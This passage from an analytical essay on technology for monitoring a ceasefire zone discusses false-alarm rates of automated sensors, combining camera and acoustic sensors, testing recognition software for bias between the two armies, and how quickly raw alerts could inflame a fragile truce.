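Suppose the cameras along one stretch of the zone record 100,000 movements a day by farmers, animals and cars, and ten of them are violations. Software that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will send the office about 1,000 false reports a day and nine or ten correct ones. If each report takes five minutes to check, checking them all will take 11 people a full shift.

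The RAND study warns that staff may then start to ignore the system, or raise its reporting threshold until it misses many real violations. The bell-curve model used earlier for human observers gives an idea of how many violations a higher threshold would miss.

| False reports a day | Violations caught |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 10 | 60% |

Even in the last row, most reports are false, and four violations in ten go unnoticed.

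Adding a second sensor is a better remedy. If an acoustic sensor is as accurate as the camera and makes independent mistakes, reports that both sensors support are correct about 47% of the time and still cover 90% of violations. Kemp, Grand-Clément, and Charap and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of sensor, although mainly for coverage and reliability. The gain is smaller if the same event misleads both sensors. For example, Ukraine will need years of mine clearance, and each controlled explosion will produce a flash, bang and tremor that resemble an artillery strike on every instrument. Checking reports against a list of planned demolitions would remove those false reports more cheaply than improving the software.

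Charap and colleagues suggest that monitors test the software by imitating violations and checking whether it detects and describes them correctly. This test measures how often the software misses violations. To measure false reports, the mission would have to check a sample of everything the software flagged, and the rule of three would again determine how large that sample must be.

Reporting errors are particularly harmful if they affect one side more than the other. A mission might buy recognition software trained on battlefield footage that mostly shows one army's equipment. If the software recognised 95% of that army's vehicles and 70% of the other's, the first army would appear to commit more violations even if both committed the same number. Kemp lists protection against accusations of bias among the advantages of technology. That protection depends on the mission testing the software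 separately on each side's equipment and sharing the results with both.

A wrong report can do damage before anybody corrects it. Charap and colleagues note that former enemies tend to read any violation as intentional and as a possible start of new fighting. Bosack gives the example of Thailand, which suspended its obligations under a peace accord with Cambodia in November 2025, on the same day that it accused Cambodia of a violation after a mine explosion. No software was to blame, but a government that acts this quickly leaves monitors little time to check an alert.

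The speed of automated monitoring can therefore work against the truce. Kemp wants both parties to have equal access to the information that monitors collect. If that includes raw alerts, each side will have about 1,000 false ones a day that it could use to accuse the other. If the mission first removes the alerts it thinks are false, each side may suspect it of hiding something. One compromise is to give both sides only checked reports at first and let officers from both armies examine the raw data together in the joint commission. An alert that seems to show an attack in progress can't wait to be checked, so it should go at once to someone who can telephone both commanders.
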